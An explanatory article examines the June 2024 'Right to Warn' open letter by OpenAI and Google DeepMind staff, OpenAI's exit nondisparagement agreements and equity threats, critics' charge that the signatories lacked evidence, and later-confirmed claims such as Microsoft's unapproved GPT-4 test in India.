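# The Right to Warn letter and the charge that its signatories were disgruntled and had no evidence

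## The exit agreements and the letter, April to June 2024

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (the Right to Warn letter). They asked AI companies to let staff speak about the technology's risks without retaliation. Critics replied that the signatories had offered few facts, and some attributed the warnings to grievance or ideology.

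That charge combines three questions: what motivated the signatories, how OpenAI had behaved, and whether advanced AI is dangerous. Evidence about one does little to answer the others. A former employee with a grudge can be right about the company, and a company can bully its departing staff while building something harmless.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, and was valued at about $80 billion by May 2024. Its declared goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. In November 2023 its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid", but he returned within days. In mid-May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. They had led the team that worked on managing the risks of very powerful models, and Leike wrote as he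 left that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Neither signed the letter. Most other former employees were saying nothing, and it soon emerged that many had signed contracts agreeing to stay silent.

### How the exit paperwork worked

OpenAI staff often got most of their expected pay as equity. Once equity has vested, the employee has earned it, and people in the industry think of it much as they think of salary already in the bank. But OpenAI was a private company, so holders couldn't sell their equity on a stock market and had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company arranged. OpenAI could therefore press departing employees by threatening to cancel their equity, or by letting them keep it but not sell it.

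Kelsey Piper, a reporter at the news site Vox, made OpenAI's exit terms public on 17 May 2024 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. OpenAI required departing employees to sign a general release, which is ordinarily just a waiver of legal claims. OpenAI's version also included a lifelong nondisparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, even with true statements or public facts. Employees could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, stood to lose all their vested equity.

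A confidentiality agreement, unlike a nondisparagement agreement, is a promise not to reveal a company's non-public information. OpenAI employees took on confidentiality duties when they joined, and those duties stayed in force whether or not they signed the exit papers. So a person who refused the nondisparagement agreement could call OpenAI reckless but was still barred from releasing internal documents to support the claim.

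*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces some of the clauses. Employees had to keep the terms secret "now and forever" and were liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur" if they breached them. The post roughly guesses that over 500 people might have signed, based on an incomplete list of former staff and without knowing who had signed what. It also points out that when such agreements are secret, outsiders can mistake former employees' silence for a lack of serious complaints.

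Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had signed the exit agreement. She replied to the post that she had assumed it still allowed reasonable, factual criticism. In her experience, confidentiality agreements and the labs' informal power over people's careers did more to keep researchers quiet.

The company still put considerable pressure on employees to sign, and most gave in. On 22 May Vox published a second article by Piper, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. In two cases the exit papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for two more weeks and got an email warning that refusing to sign "could impact your equity". When another declined to sign and sought a lawyer, the company sent him new papers with a new threat to exclude him from future tender offers unless he signed.

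It is doubtful that OpenAI could have enforced any of this. A California employment lawyer told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, told Gazetteer SF that California law treats vested options as wages, which an employer cannot make conditional on a new promise. But someone with a week to decide and most of their savings at stake could still give in to a threat that would fail in court.

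### Kokotajlo's resignation

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement. He had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, and the company asked him to forecast AI progress. Kevin Roose of the New York Times, whose article of 4 June 2024 the NZ Herald reprinted, reported that Kokotajlo had once expected AGI around 2050 and now gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2027. He put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent. Someone with those estimates will find ordinary commercial haste alarming, which matters when weighing his judgement of the company.

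Kokotajlo complained that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely slowed anything down. One of them was the deployment safety board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body meant to review new models for major risks before release. His main example was a Microsoft chatbot trial in India, though Microsoft disputes his account of it. In 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety" by spending more effort on guarding against risks and less on making its models more capable. He says Altman claimed to agree, but not much changed afterwards. This is one side's account of a private conversation, but it fits the reason he later gave publicly for leaving. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI #8*, he said he had joined hoping that OpenAI would invest much more in safety research as its systems improved, but it never did.

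He quit in April 2024, telling his team by email that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He understood from the exit papers and his exchanges with the company that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days unless he signed. After talking it over with his wife, he told OpenAI that he could not sign because he thought the policy was unethical.

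Kokotajlo told Roose that the equity was worth roughly $1.7 million; TIME later put it at about $2 million. There was no market price to check either figure against. On LessWrong, where a user named simeon_c had suggested that donors make up part of the loss, Kokotajlo guessed that the equity was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He wrote there that he had wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company, and added, "I'm not sure what I'd want to say yet though". He also noted that he was still under the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining.

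### What OpenAI took back

Altman replied to Piper's first article on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would, but acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling it. He called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier.

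The documents in Piper's second article were hard to reconcile with Altman's statement. Kwon had signed a separation letter telling the leaver, "you are required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep vested units. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that holds OpenAI's equity. Under those papers, former employees lost their equity if they did not sign a release in time, and the company had absolute discretion over who could take part in tender offers. OpenAI did not respond when Vox asked whether this contradicted Altman's statement.

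Altman may have signed the provision without reading it, as people do with long documents, but that would mean a chief executive did not notice he was approving the power to strip his staff of their pay. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, did not accept that explanation. In a court declaration reported by Fortune (2025), he stated that Altman "had directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge" of the company's practices. Markov made the statement under oath, but he had a stake in the rivalry. He by then worked at Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration supported one side in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

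In a message to former employees on 23 May, quoted by CNBC and relayed by Slashdot, OpenAI acknowledged that they "may have been informed" that they had to sign a nondisparagement provision to keep their units. In the text Bloomberg saw for *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company promised that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the person had signed. It also said it would drop the clause from its standard exit papers and release people who had already agreed to it, except where the promise not to disparage was mutual.

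The emails varied in wording. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February 2024, quoted the phrase "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, before the equity threat existed, received one stating that OpenAI "is releasing you" from the nondisparagement and nonsolicitation provisions. A release ends the obligation, but the wording Saunders quoted leaves the contract in force and states only the company's current intention, which later management could change. Zvi Mowshowitz found it not very reassuring for that reason, and Barnes pointed out that her original agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both parties, a requirement that an email from OpenAI alone does not meet.

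Schlatter's email freed him to criticise OpenAI but not to mention the agreement, so he had to ask the company's permission before telling anyone it had released him from it. The release seems to have been broad. Piper wrote in June that she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, apart from people with mutual agreements, and that people who had left earlier could reliably get released by asking.

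OpenAI was vaguer about tender offers. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell "at the same price" as others and that it did not expect this to change. But CNBC found that in at least two tender offers, former employees could sell up to $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million.

Kokotajlo ultimately kept his stake. Piper first reported that he had surrendered it, which was accurate at the time, but the promise of 23 May covered people who had refused to sign, and Lessig, who had become his lawyer, wrote in June that OpenAI had restored the equity. 80,000 Hours later introduced him on its podcast as "risking" millions, which is correct. His belief in April that the money was gone matters more to the question of motive.

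### The letter

After the Vox story, Lessig offered Kokotajlo free legal services, and Kokotajlo referred other former employees who felt the same way to Lessig. The letter followed within three weeks.

The risks of AI range from deeper inequality and misinformation to the loss of control over autonomous systems, possibly ending in human extinction, and AI companies have acknowledged them. The companies also have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signatories do not believe that special corporate structures (OpenAI's nonprofit board was the obvious example) are enough to change this. The companies have information the public lacks about what their systems can do, how good their safeguards are, and how likely various harms are. They have only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with anyone else. Until there is effective government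 oversight, current and former employees are among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns with anyone except the company that may be at fault. Whistleblower law mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and much of what worries the signatories is not yet illegal.

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, gave a hypothetical example in a statement of his own. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, a voluntary set of commitments on testing its models for serious risks. If managers under commercial pressure gave the testing team too little time, the company would break a public promise without breaking the law, and an employee who noticed could complain only to the company.

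The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. To make or enforce no agreement that bars risk-related criticism, and to punish no such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. To set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take risk-related concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also raise such concerns in public so long as they protect trade secrets.
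4. Not to retaliate against staff who publish risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed.

The first principle is aimed at the exit agreements, and OpenAI had already conceded most of it. The fourth, on confidentiality agreements, would require much more of companies, and even sympathetic readers objected to it. Under it, staff should not release confidential information needlessly, and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. If there is none, they may go straight to the public.

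The signatories do not accuse any named company of a particular act in the letter. They argue for a rule, based on general claims about incentives and secrecy that a reader could accept or reject without knowing anything about life inside OpenAI. The accusations against OpenAI came the same day through other channels, mainly Roose's article, in which Kokotajlo said the company was "recklessly racing" to be first to AGI. People who later argued about missing evidence often treated the letter and the article as one document.

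Of the thirteen signatories, eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Eight were former employees and five were current. Six OpenAI signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked there. The named former OpenAI employees were Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler; Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked there. Roose described a group that included nine OpenAI insiders, two fewer than the letter lists. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter but were not signatories.

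Nanda's signature is hard to reconcile with the view that the letter was an attempt to settle scores with OpenAI. Judging by the affiliations in the letter, he had never worked there, and he said publicly that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers. He signed partly to make clear that the request was addressed to every company building AGI.

OpenAI responded that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Axios reported in *OpenAI insiders' call* that the company also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" for staff and a new safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders. Both were internal, whereas the channel proposed in the second principle would also reach regulators and an independent body.

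## The critics' charge and the signatories' replies, June 2024

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, complained about the missing evidence on the day the letter came out. In *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, he warned that anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would probably be disappointed. By his count, Roose's article contained one specific complaint from Kokotajlo, about the India test, and Microsoft denied it. Newton co-hosts the podcast Hard Fork with Roose, so he had no obvious reason to belittle the story.

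His count is fair if it covers only complaints about how OpenAI handled a model. Roose also reported the exit agreements, which were specific and by then well documented. But they concern how OpenAI treated people who left, and are little evidence of how carefully it tested its models.

Newton also complained that people who sign such letters don't connect their fears to the products and policies of the companies they worry about, and have "surprisingly little to say" about what safe development would look like. He was losing patience with the argument. Over the previous year, he thought, the harms from language models had been more funny than terrifying, and OpenAI's first account of covert influence operations using its products contained little of note. He expected sceptics to repeat the familiar charge and take the letter as more proof that "AI doomers" warn of disaster without compelling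 evidence. Newton himself concluded that people inside AI companies should be able to talk openly about what they see.

Kristian Hammond, who directs Northwestern University's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI), was blunter in *The Open Letter*. He had expected the signatories to set out dangers such as bias, misinformation and loss of control over autonomous systems, but their letter was about regulation and non-disclosure agreements. He found it "baffling" that they worried about "a piece of paper they signed". He argued that if they believed the danger was real, they should speak up and take the consequences. In his view, they were clever people who would always find something else to do, and they could write books.

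Hammond wrongly described the signatories as former employees of OpenAI. Five of the thirteen still worked at the companies in question, and two came from Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo had also already done much of what Hammond asked by refusing to sign away his right to criticise, even though he thought refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth. But part of the complaint is fair, because nobody needs inside information to write about bias or misinformation, and thirteen insiders with the attention of the world's press could have explained which dangers worried them most and why.

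A critic could take this argument further than either man did. The signatories had a well-known lawyer and a sympathetic reporter, OpenAI had promised in writing to leave their vested equity alone, and some of them had spent years inside the company. If they had seen something terrible, surely one of them would have said so, even if a contract forbade it. Instead, the public got a disputed story about a chatbot trial and a request for better reporting rules.

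### Grievance and ideology

The other half of the charge, that the signatories were disgruntled or driven by ideology, is harder to trace to a named critic. Roose mentioned critics who accuse the effective altruism movement of promoting doomsday scenarios, but he didn't name them, and they were accusing the movement rather than the signatories.

Zvi Mowshowitz collected two gibes that come closer to the charge. A commenter called Anton read the fourth principle as claiming a right to leak anything to anyone "if the vibes are off", and wondered whether the signatories were dishonest or just lacked self-awareness. Mike Cook mocked OpenAI's former staff for being "overpaid to build the torment nexus" (internet shorthand for an invention that people had been warned not to build) and only then having doubts. Someone who fully agreed with the signatories about the danger could make the same objection.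 Neither man called them disgruntled, an accusation that circulated mostly without a named author.

OpenAI didn't make this charge either. In a statement that Android Authority (2024) published on 4 June, the company expressed confidence in its "scientific approach to addressing risk" and promised to keep engaging with governments and civil society. It didn't attack anyone's motives, and it didn't answer the accusation of recklessness in any detail. Google declined to comment.

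Still, critics had some basis for an argument from ideology. In the article that the NZ Herald reprinted, Roose reported that some of the former employees had ties to effective altruism, which he described as a utilitarian-inspired movement that had come to focus on existential threats from AI. Kokotajlo had worked at an AI safety organisation before he joined OpenAI, and he put the chance of catastrophe at 70 per cent. Critics could argue that people who expect a technology to end in disaster will find any company that builds it reckless, whatever the company does, so their judgment is weak evidence about the company.

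This is a good argument against taking the word "reckless" on trust. Two people could agree on everything OpenAI had done and still disagree about whether it was reckless, because one put the chance of catastrophe at 70 per cent and the other at 1 per cent. The argument is much weaker against factual claims, such as whether the deployment safety board approved a particular trial, because they don't depend on anyone's estimate of that chance.

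The signatories also sought support from people who did not share that estimate. Hilton wrote that he hoped for support from the open-source community, researchers who study fairness and accountability in AI, and people worried about catastrophe. He did not think the issues were "specific to any one flavor of risk". Kokotajlo acknowledged on 4 June that "reasonable minds can disagree about whether AGI will happen soon", but argued that it was foolish to put so few resources into preparing for it.

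The grievance theory doesn't fit the dates. By Kokotajlo's account, he was urging Altman to change course in 2023. In his resignation email he told his team, "The world isn't ready, and we aren't ready", and worried that OpenAI was "rushing forward regardless and rationalising our actions". The dispute over his equity began only as he was leaving, so it can't have started his concern, though it may have sharpened his view of the company.

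Some people who left that spring were angry. Mowshowitz quotes a CNBC report on a message, seen by CNBC, that one employee posted on OpenAI's internal Slack after resigning. The employee was "shocked and angered" by the news about the equity provisions, and said the leadership's responses had "completely broken" their trust. "Disgruntled" is a fair word for that. But the provisions existed and the company had apologised for them, so in this case the documents behind the grievance are also evidence of OpenAI's conduct.

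The named signatories mostly wrote in a milder tone. Kokotajlo applauded OpenAI for promising to change its policies and sent his former colleagues "much love and respect". Hilton credited the company with withdrawing a clause under which staff fired for breaching confidentiality could lose vested equity. Carroll Wainwright, who had left OpenAI only the week before, described it as full of thoughtful people committed to its mission, but over six months he had lost much of his faith that the nonprofit board could control the for-profit subsidiary. The polite tone is weak evidence about what they felt, since anyone can adopt one.

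Kokotajlo also rejected the idea of an organised walkout. He told Fortune (2024) in August that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. "It's not been like a coordinated thing," he said. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up." His remark applies to the resignations and not to the letter, which was coordinated.

The best evidence of his sincerity is that he refused to sign the exit agreement even though he believed he would lose his equity. But people often make large sacrifices for false beliefs, so his refusal doesn't show that his forecast is accurate or that his description of OpenAI is complete. It also doesn't show that the other twelve signatories were sincere.

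By 4 June, OpenAI's promise about vested equity had made signing the letter financially safer than refusing the exit papers had been. Some risk remained because, as Saunders pointed out, the company still hadn't clarified whether it would stop its critics from ever selling their equity.

Two years later Kokotajlo was still putting the risk at 70 per cent, at least according to the publicity for The Diary Of CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026). The podcast presented this as the chance of human extinction, a narrower outcome than the catastrophic harm he had described to Roose. Holding to the estimate for that long looks more like conviction than resentment, but it doesn't show whether the estimate is right.

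The five signatories who still had their jobs don't fit the description of embittered ex-employees. Four of them worked at OpenAI, and Kokotajlo told Roose that they had stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. Because these four are anonymous, outsiders can't tell what they worked on or had seen. Their signatures show that there was dissent inside the company, but not whether it was well informed.

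Few people signed the letter. When the board fired Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit unless he returned, and Newton thought most of them seemed content under the new regime. But he also noted that employees stood to make millions from their equity if the company kept growing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, had declined to sign the staff letter backing Altman and says there was pressure to sign it. Anyone who discounts the people who warned because they may hold a grudge should also discount the employees who didn't warn, because they had a large financial stake.

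### What confidentiality can explain

Newton himself suggested the signatories' best defence, that the agreements they had signed might forbid them to say more. But Kokotajlo had never signed the nondisparagement agreement, so only his confidentiality agreement could explain why he gave so few details in June.

Saunders explained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that such an agreement can cover much more than trade secrets (information that would help another organisation copy a system). For example, if managers openly said in meetings that they didn't care whether their AI made fair decisions, an employee who repeated this outside would be in breach, even though competitors couldn't use the information. Saunders added that praise from employees "rings hollow" if praise is all they can offer in public.

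Beth Barnes blamed researchers' silence mainly on confidentiality and the labs' informal power. She said a lab might become less keen to collaborate on research, enforce its rules more strictly against a critic, or make life harder for the critic's colleagues. She also thought that many researchers wanted to remain neutral experts and not become campaigners. All of this would keep people quiet about serious and trivial problems alike, even if nobody acted in bad faith.

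If people would stay quiet whether or not they had something to report, outsiders can infer very little from their silence, and critics can't treat missing detail as proof that there was nothing to tell. But a reader in June 2024 still had no way to know whether a signatory was holding back something important.

Confidentiality had not stopped some former employees from disclosing details. Kokotajlo told Roose about the India test, which was not widely known. Aschenbrenner went further the same month, in a podcast interview that Mowshowitz summarises. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's secrets were poorly protected against espionage, and had shared it with the board after a major security incident. He said the company reprimanded him for this and later told him that the memo was why it was firing him rather than just warning him. This is one side of a dispute over a dismissal,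 but it shows that a former employee could describe a specific failure and the events around it without publishing anything that would help a competitor build a model.

At least one signatory had a specific complaint about OpenAI in June, though the letter doesn't mention it. In September, William Saunders told a US Senate subcommittee that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4 (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). He had left the company in February, so he already knew this when he signed. He gave the senators no dates or documents, and the testimony is still his word against the company's assurances.

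The signatories were probably not holding back a secret about a terrifying machine. Kantrowitz (2024), in *AI Employees Should Have a "Right To Warn" About Looming Trouble*, wrote in late June that the safety staff had left OpenAI because of how the company worked, not because of an unsafe breakthrough. They feared that OpenAI, run as it was, might overlook future dangers. Saunders said much the same to the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus that summer. According to Marcus, in *Scoop*, Saunders thought that current AI was "not all that scary" but that future AI might be. He couldn't discuss unreleased products, but he said they weren't what worried him. He worried about how OpenAI or any other company would release a dangerous system if it ever had one, and that a single chief executive could make that decision over everyone's objections.

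That concedes a good deal to Newton, who had complained that the harms so far were minor. It also means that he and Hammond were partly asking for the wrong kind of evidence, since no one can produce a danger that is still in the future. Someone who predicts that a company will handle such a danger badly can point to smaller things it has already handled badly, but the signatories offered little evidence of this kind.

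Confidentiality doesn't answer Newton's point about products and policies, because OpenAI's releases and safety commitments were public. A former employee could have taken any launch of the previous two years and explained what a more careful company would have done, without revealing anything confidential. Saunders came closer to answering Newton when he told Roose that he hadn't signed up for an attitude of "Let's put things out into the world and see what happens", but Roose's article doesn't connect that attitude to a particular release. By August, two months after Newton asked what safe development would require, Saunders was drafting nine principles for high-risk decisions, which Marcus saw. One, which begins to answer Newton's question, was to avoid imposing significant risks on others "without overwhelming evidence of net benefit".

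### A request and an accusation

Newton and Roose interviewed Kokotajlo on 7 June in Hard Fork's *A Conversation With Prime Minister Justin Trudeau of Canada* (2024). The podcast advertised the interview as an account of why he had risked almost $2 million to warn of a "reckless culture". He had posted a written statement of his case three days earlier, and most of it requires no inside knowledge. In it he repeated the letter's argument about profit motives and lack of oversight, and added that research on understanding and controlling AI systems is still in its infancy.

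A reader can accept all of that without knowing anything about OpenAI, and it is enough to support the request for a reporting channel. Companies don't wait for proof of fraud before they let staff report it. Hilton's example of the rushed testing team also supports the view that staff need somewhere outside the company to report a broken commitment, whether or not anyone has broken one yet.

Nanda's signature makes sense only on this reading. He had nothing to warn about and no specific criticism of how his employers treated whistleblowers. He signed because he thought AGI could pose an existential threat and that any lab trying to build it "must prove itself worthy of public trust". His support counts in favor of protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI had behaved badly. The same is true of anyone else who signed for his reasons.

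OpenAI responded to the request by saying it already had a channel. According to its policy on raising concerns, it introduced an anonymous hotline in April 2024, before the letter. Its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible legal or policy violations, and some issues may go to the board's audit committee. An employee who thought the leadership was taking a lawful but dangerous risk would therefore be complaining to departments that answer to that leadership. Saunders objected to this kind of arrangement and wanted reports to reach a regulator or an independent body at the same time as the board.

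He also suggested that the independent body could announce that it had received several confidential concerns about an issue and believed the company was not behaving responsibly, without publishing the details. This would have helped with the problem Newton raised. Outsiders would still have to trust an organisation, but one that had seen the evidence and had no stake in the company, whereas in June 2024 they had to choose between the word of former employees and the word of OpenAI.

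Newton, despite his complaints, ended up supporting the request. But Kokotajlo went beyond asking for a procedure when he told Roose that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first. Calling a company reckless means claiming that it knew of a serious risk and went ahead without reasonable care. Supporting that claim requires some account of what the company knew and which precautions it skipped. The general argument about incentives can't support it, because that argument applies equally to a company that resists those incentives.

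Kokotajlo's evidence for this was his account of a private conversation with Altman, his observation that safety procedures rarely slowed anything down, and the India test. Leike's public complaint about "shiny products" supported him, but like Kokotajlo's observation, it was an insider's judgement given without an example. The India test was the claim that outsiders had the best chance of checking, and Microsoft was flatly denying it on 4 June.

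## What came out later about the signatories' claims

Microsoft withdrew its denial within three days. On 7 June 2024 Transformer, a weekly newsletter about AI, reported that after the New York Times published Roose's article, the company admitted that Kokotajlo was telling the truth. The rest of the signatories' case took longer to come out, and much of it still depends on the word of people who have left OpenAI.

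### The India test

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and it soon began behaving strangely. Roose, who would later write the article about Kokotajlo, published disturbing conversations in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, an old Microsoft code name. A Microsoft executive defended it by tweeting that Sydney had run abroad "in several markets for a year with no one complaining". Semafor reported that he later acknowledged his team had apparently missed some cases.

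Ben Schmidt, of the data-mapping firm Nomic, found a complaint on Microsoft's website, apparently from November 2022. It seemed to describe the chatbot behaviour that had just become famous. He concluded that Microsoft had tried the chatbot in India and Indonesia before releasing it in the US. Fortune (2023) reported the find and said Gary Marcus had asked whether Microsoft knew in November how "crazy" the chatbot could get and "powered through" anyway.

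The public already knew in early 2023 that an odd chatbot had been talking to people in India. Outsiders didn't know which model it ran on or whether anyone had reviewed it first. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". That may well be true, but it doesn't establish which model the chatbot used two years later.

Kokotajlo claimed that Bing in India was running an unreleased version of GPT-4 and that Microsoft hadn't obtained the deployment safety board's approval. He said the board found out through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely.

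Part of this was second-hand. Roose attributed the first claim to what "some OpenAI employees believed", and Kokotajlo had heard from others that the approval was missing. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw said that the India tests had used no OpenAI model. He added that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. A reader on 4 June had good reason to be cautious, since a former OpenAI employee was repeating what he had heard about another company's product, and that company contradicted him.

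Transformer reported within days of the original article that Microsoft had reversed its denial and confirmed the testing. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* wrongly places the confirmation after April 2026, when the New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman. In a letter to Altman that cites the Times article, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan also wrote that Microsoft had first denied the testing and then reversed course. The confusion may come partly from reprints, because the NZ Herald's version includes Shaw's denial but no correction.

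How much Microsoft conceded is less clear. According to Transformer's summary, it conceded the first two claims, that GPT-4 was running in India and that the safety board hadn't approved it. Warren and Trahan mention only that Microsoft reversed its position on whether the testing took place. Neither source reports Microsoft admitting that the board then did nothing, which is the claim most relevant to judging OpenAI.

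Two witnesses later gave accounts relevant to that claim. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes them from the New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. As board member Tasha McCauley was leaving a meeting in December 2022, an employee pulled her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the board without mentioning it. Hilton, who still worked at OpenAI at the time, told the reporters, "It just was kind of completely ignored." He could have meant either the review requirement or the breach itself.

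Another problem besides the India test came out of that meeting. Altman had assured the board that a safety panel had approved various features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, another board member, asked for the documentation and learned that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features, one that let users fine-tune the model for particular tasks and one that deployed it as a personal assistant.

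Neither McCauley nor Hilton is a neutral witness, since McCauley was on the board that fired Altman and Hilton signed the letter. But their story wasn't new in 2026. A year earlier, Windows Central had relayed a Wall Street Journal report that an independent board member learned of the India test from an employee after a meeting Altman had attended. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment among the red flags that led the board to fire Altman. Microsoft's admission is still the best evidence, because making it was against the company's interest.

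Microsoft also deserves much of the blame. It ran the test, and it had helped write the joint requirement for the board's approval. Microsoft has said that the two companies defined capability thresholds, and that a model that crossed one needed a review before its "first release or downstream deployment". They set up this process in 2021, before the India test. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that its early model could give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers in Bing.

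Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI had advised against the India test and that Microsoft hadn't told OpenAI's leadership about it. If OpenAI's leaders didn't know at the time, Altman's silence at the board meeting would look less damning. But Madhyamam is unreliable on when Microsoft confirmed the test, and it doesn't report when Altman found out.

The confirmation proves that Microsoft bypassed a safety review while real people were using the model. It also shows that what Kokotajlo had heard from colleagues was right on the main point, and that the denial Newton cited against his one specific complaint about a model no longer stands. It doesn't show that anyone came to serious harm. The known consequences are complaints about a chatbot's behaviour, and Farrow and Marantz write that these lapses caused no security crises. Mowshowitz thinks the test had permanent effects because it put the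 idea of Sydney into the data used to train later models. But Bing's public launch made Sydney famous worldwide a few months later, so most of those effects would probably have occurred without the test.

### Whether safety lost out to products

Leike and Kokotajlo both made the broader complaint that OpenAI neglected safety work as it hurried to release products. One bypassed review can't establish that. The most measurable test is OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give its newly announced superalignment team, led by Leike and Sutskever, 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date". Farrow and Marantz estimate that this could have been worth more than a billion dollars. Leike told them that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool".

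Aschenbrenner, who worked on the team, said in June 2024 that OpenAI had broken the promise, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of his interview. The New Yorker later reported that, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it, the team got between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's computing power. One researcher said that most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes this account, but the article gives no competing figure from the company.

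The two percentages may not measure the same thing. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement, while the team members seem to have been describing a share of everything the company had. If OpenAI was buying chips quickly, it could have kept the promise even as the team's share of the total fell. But for 1 to 2 per cent of the later total to equal 20 per cent of the earlier one, OpenAI's computing power would have had to grow ten- to twentyfold before the team dissolved the following year, which seems unlikely. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic. If she said that, the dispute over percentages hardly matters, because a senior executive was conceding that the team would not get what OpenAI had announced.

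Hilton's hypothetical example of a rushed testing team closely resembled what had happened in the spring of 2024, when OpenAI squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into a single week. An OpenAI representative, quoted in the Sun Journal, responded that the testing team had the full support of top executives. He had seen in April that the schedule would be tight and had agreed with them on a "fallback plan" to release an earlier version that the team had already tested if the tests turned up anything alarming. The team also did dry runs and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

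This is a better answer than a general assurance, because OpenAI had spent money on preparation and had something else to release if the tests went badly. But a fallback only helps if the testers have enough time to find the problem that would trigger it, and the critics doubted that they did.

In another case, Altman apparently tried to skip the approval step. Farrow and Marantz found the episode in memos that Sutskever wrote for the board in 2023. As OpenAI prepared to release GPT-4 Turbo, Altman told Murati that the model didn't need safety approval, citing Jason Kwon, then the general counsel. She checked with Kwon, who replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". An OpenAI representative told the reporters it was "not a big deal". That may be right, since the article describes no harm from it. But Sutskever and Murati were senior executives, and neither signed the Right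 to Warn letter, so the concern extended beyond a small group of alarmed researchers.

The safety departures are weaker evidence. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that nearly half of the AGI safety staff had left within months, by Kokotajlo's count. The figure comes from one former employee and depends on whom he regarded as a safety researcher. People also leave for better offers or because their manager has gone. Losing that many would reduce how much safety work a company could do whatever their reasons, at least until it hired replacements, but we can infer less from it about whether the people who left were right about the company.

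*New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) covered a report that gathered concerns about Altman's leadership and OpenAI's commitment to safety. Such a collection is useful for finding the original accounts, but repeating them doesn't add new witnesses.

### The securities complaint

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a letter complaining about OpenAI's contracts. They alleged that the company's nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that OpenAI made employees waive the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

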